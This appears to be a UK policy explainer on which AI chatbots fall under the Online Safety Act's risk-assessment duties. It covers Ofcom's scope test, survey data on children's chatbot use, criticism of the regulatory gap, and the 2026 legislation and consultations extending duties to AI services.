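It is unclear how much examples would help. Snapchat's poor ratings did not result from a missing example, and Ofcom has not yet decided whether X failed to reassess Grok. A company that ignores the duty would probably ignore a longer list too. Examples would most help providers that want to comply but cannot tell whether a change counts. On balance, the general tests are adequate for a new AI tool but too vague for changes to an existing one. Ofcom could fix much of this by adding two examples to its list: replacing the model behind an AI feature, and relaxing the restrictions on what the feature will produce.

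## Which AI chatbots the duty reaches

The duty to assess risk applies to an AI chatbot only if the chatbot is, or is part of, a user-to-user service or a search service. That depends on what people can do with the chatbot, so one that gives dangerous answers can still fall outside the Act. Ofcom explained how the test works in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (November 2024) and added a list of exclusions a year later in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025).

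Ofcom wrote the letter after several distressing incidents. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users of a chatbot platform had also made chatbots that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British girls who had died.

### The scope test

A provider must assess the risks of a chatbot service if any of the following is true:

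- **Users can share the chatbot's output with other users of the service.** This includes group chats in which several people talk to the chatbot at once. The chatbot can be the whole service or a small part of a social network.
- **Users can make their own chatbots and offer them to other users.** Ofcom treats whatever these chatbots produce as user-generated content.
- **The chatbot can search more than one website or database.** This covers tools that add to the results of an existing search engine, as well as standalone chatbots that use live results from the internet.

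A separate part of the Act covers services that can generate pornography. It requires them to use highly effective age checks to keep children away from that content, but it does not require a risk assessment. According to the letter, this part applies to pornography in image, video or audio form, so an app that only writes sexual stories appears to fall outside it.

The Act treats AI-generated content that people share on a user-to-user service the same as human-made content. A deepfake that promotes a fraud counts as fraud material, whether the user made it on the platform or uploaded it from elsewhere.

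A chatbot is outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself and not with other users, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. The table applies this test to three invented products, with one variation.

| Product | How the Act treats it | Must the provider assess risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app: each user talks privately to characters made by the company, with no web search | Not covered | No |
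| The same app, if it can also make pornographic images | Pornography service | No, but it must check ages |
| Library of characters that users make for each other | User-to-user service | Yes |
| Assistant that searches the live web | Search service | Yes, under the narrower duty for search |

The companion app comes into scope as a user-to-user service if the company makes a small design change, such as adding group chats or a public feed of conversations. A user who posts a screenshot of a conversation on a social network does not bring the app into scope, and the post is part of the social network's risks.

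The provider of the character library has to consider what a user-made character might write to someone in private, because that text is user-generated content. The position is less clear for characters that the provider adds. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a chatbot controlled by the provider is regulated content at all, even on a service that the Act covers. If it is not, the provider could owe safety duties only for the user-made characters in its library.

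The provider of a search service must assess the risk of illegal content in or through its search results, and an answer that the assistant writes without searching is arguably not a search result. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, likewise says that pictures and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic. The assistant's provider may therefore have to assess its web answers but not its image generator. A shop's help chatbot that searches only the shop's own website would not be a search service.

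### How many people use chatbots

Ofcom research published on 24 November 2026 found that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so every day.

The survey covered 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the online safety education group Children of the Digital Age. The article gives the 81% figure for internet users across the whole 8 to 17 age range. Among children who used chatbots, 53% had used them for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to, and they could give more than one reason. Adults also use chatbots for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight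 in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

These figures show that chatbot use is normal among children, but they do not measure how many children use chatbots that the Act does not cover. That number may be fairly small. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) says that the Act already covers the majority of the chatbots children use most.

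The survey did not measure harm either. A child who talks to a chatbot for company may just enjoy the story, while one who asks it for advice about a serious problem may not think of that as companionship. The 9% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many children are at risk, and could be too high or too low.

In the government's consultation, 80% of those who answered the full version thought chatbots that mimic friendship posed particular risks, as did 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. People chose whether to respond, so these percentages may not represent the public.

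### Who is to blame for the gap

Ofcom argues that it can act only on harms the Act covers, using the powers it has been given, and that any change is for government and Parliament to decide. It must therefore look at what each service lets people do, and may reach different conclusions about two versions of the same chatbot. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, explains that in Grok's case, Ofcom decided in early February 2026 not to investigate xAI, which provides the standalone Grok app, but continued to investigate X.

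The government reads the law the same way. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), which announced the government's latest proposals, said that the scope of the Act had prevented Ofcom from investigating standalone Grok as it investigated X. If Ofcom had stretched the definitions to include private chatbots, a provider would have had good grounds to challenge it in court.

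The Molly Rose Foundation, set up in Molly Russell's memory, called Ofcom's stance muddled. The open letter gives this criticism some support, because it describes at length what the Act covers but never plainly states what the Act leaves out. Ofcom took another 13 months to publish a list of exclusions. Parents who read about the American teenager in the letter's first paragraph could easily have assumed that the Act covered every chatbot of that kind.

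The more serious complaint is that the Act itself can treat identical conversations differently. If a teenager talks to a fictional character that another user made, the provider must assess the risk, but if the company made the same character, it may have no duty at all. A company could also take its product out of the Act's scope by removing group chats and web search, while keeping the private conversations that caused the concern.

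Ministers have accepted this point. Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI services. Ofcom was slow to explain the limits of its powers, but it seems to have described them correctly. Only a change in the law could remove those limits.

### Whether the existing duties suit private conversations

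There is also a case against simply extending the current duties to every chatbot, because many of those duties assume that one person posts something and others see it. The measures Ofcom recommends in its letter include content moderation teams that can quickly take down illegal posts. A private conversation with a chatbot has no post to take down, and only the user, who may be a child who trusts the chatbot, could report it.

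The difficulty of identifying intent in a chatbot's answer can also affect whether the duty applies. Taylor Wessing points out that if the answer does not meet the definition of illegal content, the service has no content it must act on.

Harm may also build up over weeks without any single answer being illegal. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, considers such risks. Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle arguments with friends and gradually stops talking to them. Each reply could be harmless by itself, so a provider that tested only single requests could miss the harm.

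These are good reasons to write new safety measures for chatbots, but weaker arguments against risk assessment. A chatbot's provider can simulate long conversations with it before launch, while a social network has no comparable way to test what millions of users will post. Private conversations may therefore be easier to assess in advance than shared content, even though they are harder to moderate afterwards.

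Some of the published criticism concerns age limits more than risk assessment, and a duty to assess risk need not involve age verification or bans. CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, argues that lawmakers wrote age-check laws for platforms without chatbots in mind. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a US technology think tank, objects to legislators reusing age verification and bans from social media policy.

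*Children Online*, by the trade association techUK, asks the government to limit new obligations to companion services and exclude AI features built into other products, because the risks are different. This would exempt many low-risk tools, such as a writing aid in a word processor. But a child can turn to a homework assistant for emotional support, and a law that depended on how a company labels its product would not cover that use. A test based on how the chatbot behaves in long personal conversations would be harder for companies to avoid.

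### What the government has enacted and proposed

The government announced a crackdown on illegal content from chatbots in February 2026 and proposed a new power in March. Parliament passed it at the end of April as part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The section lets ministers make regulations that bring further AI services into scope. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes what the regulations may do:

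- give providers duties similar to the existing ones on illegal content;
- exempt some types of service, or cover only those that meet a threshold;
- apply to services based abroad that people in the UK can use, if there are reasonable grounds to believe they pose a material risk of significant harm;
- give Ofcom duties similar to its current ones on the Register of Risks and Risk Profiles.

The last of these could partly settle the argument about whether Ofcom should name generative AI as a risk factor. If the regulations include it, Ofcom will have to publish evidence and a checklist for illegal content that AI services generate, and will no longer be able to put this off until a wider review. However, this would not necessarily change the Profiles for social networks and other services that the Act already covers.

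Providers will have to assess risk only if regulations made under the power require it. The government began consulting on those regulations on 8 December 2026, according to a press release from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The consultation is about which services to cover and what to require of them. The services under consideration include image, video and audio generators and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. The government says that once services are fully in scope, their providers will have to assess and reduce the risk of the service producing illegal content. The maximum fine would be the same as under the current Act. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

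Under these proposals, the provider of the companion app in the table would probably have to do its first risk assessment, unless an exemption or threshold excluded it. It would have to consider, for example, whether its characters might encourage a user to attempt suicide or help someone commit fraud. Ministers have said they want duties tailored to how chatbots work, so the assessment may differ from a social network's.

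Critics have objected that the power leaves too much to ministers. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reports that the amendment let ministers rewrite any part of the Act to deal with illegal material that AI produces. The UK government replies that ministers may use the power only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services for priority offences, and that Parliament must approve the regulations. It also argues that waiting for another bill would take too long. The argument for speed is reasonable, but Parliament has approved the power without knowing which services it will cover.

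Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed a more direct approach in an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. It would have required online services, including generative AI models, to assess how likely people were to use them to create images of child sexual abuse. Providers already regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days. The enacted section on image generators, section 72 of the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), omits this duty and instead makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence was not in force when the Act passed. It would probably not apply to a general chatbot that some people misuse, because the tool must be made or adapted to create such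 images.

Section 216A also leaves out content that is legal but harmful to children, such as much of the material that promotes eating disorders. The UK Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) gives ministers a separate power to require services to restrict children's access. Stephenson Harwood notes that the restrictions could apply to a whole service or to particular features, and could include time limits.

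The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out plans in July 2026 to keep under-18s off chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and to stop other chatbots from offering children sexual role-play. Chatbots will also have to give under-18s regular breaks, though the government has yet to decide how often or for how long. It is considering further action on harmful mental health advice, including bans on certain services for children. Chatbots typically used for business or customer service will be exempt from the measures.

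These plans do not include a children's risk assessment for chatbots currently outside the Act. A companion app could therefore have to assess whether it produces illegal content and interrupt children's conversations for breaks, but not have to assess whether its characters encourage children to starve themselves.
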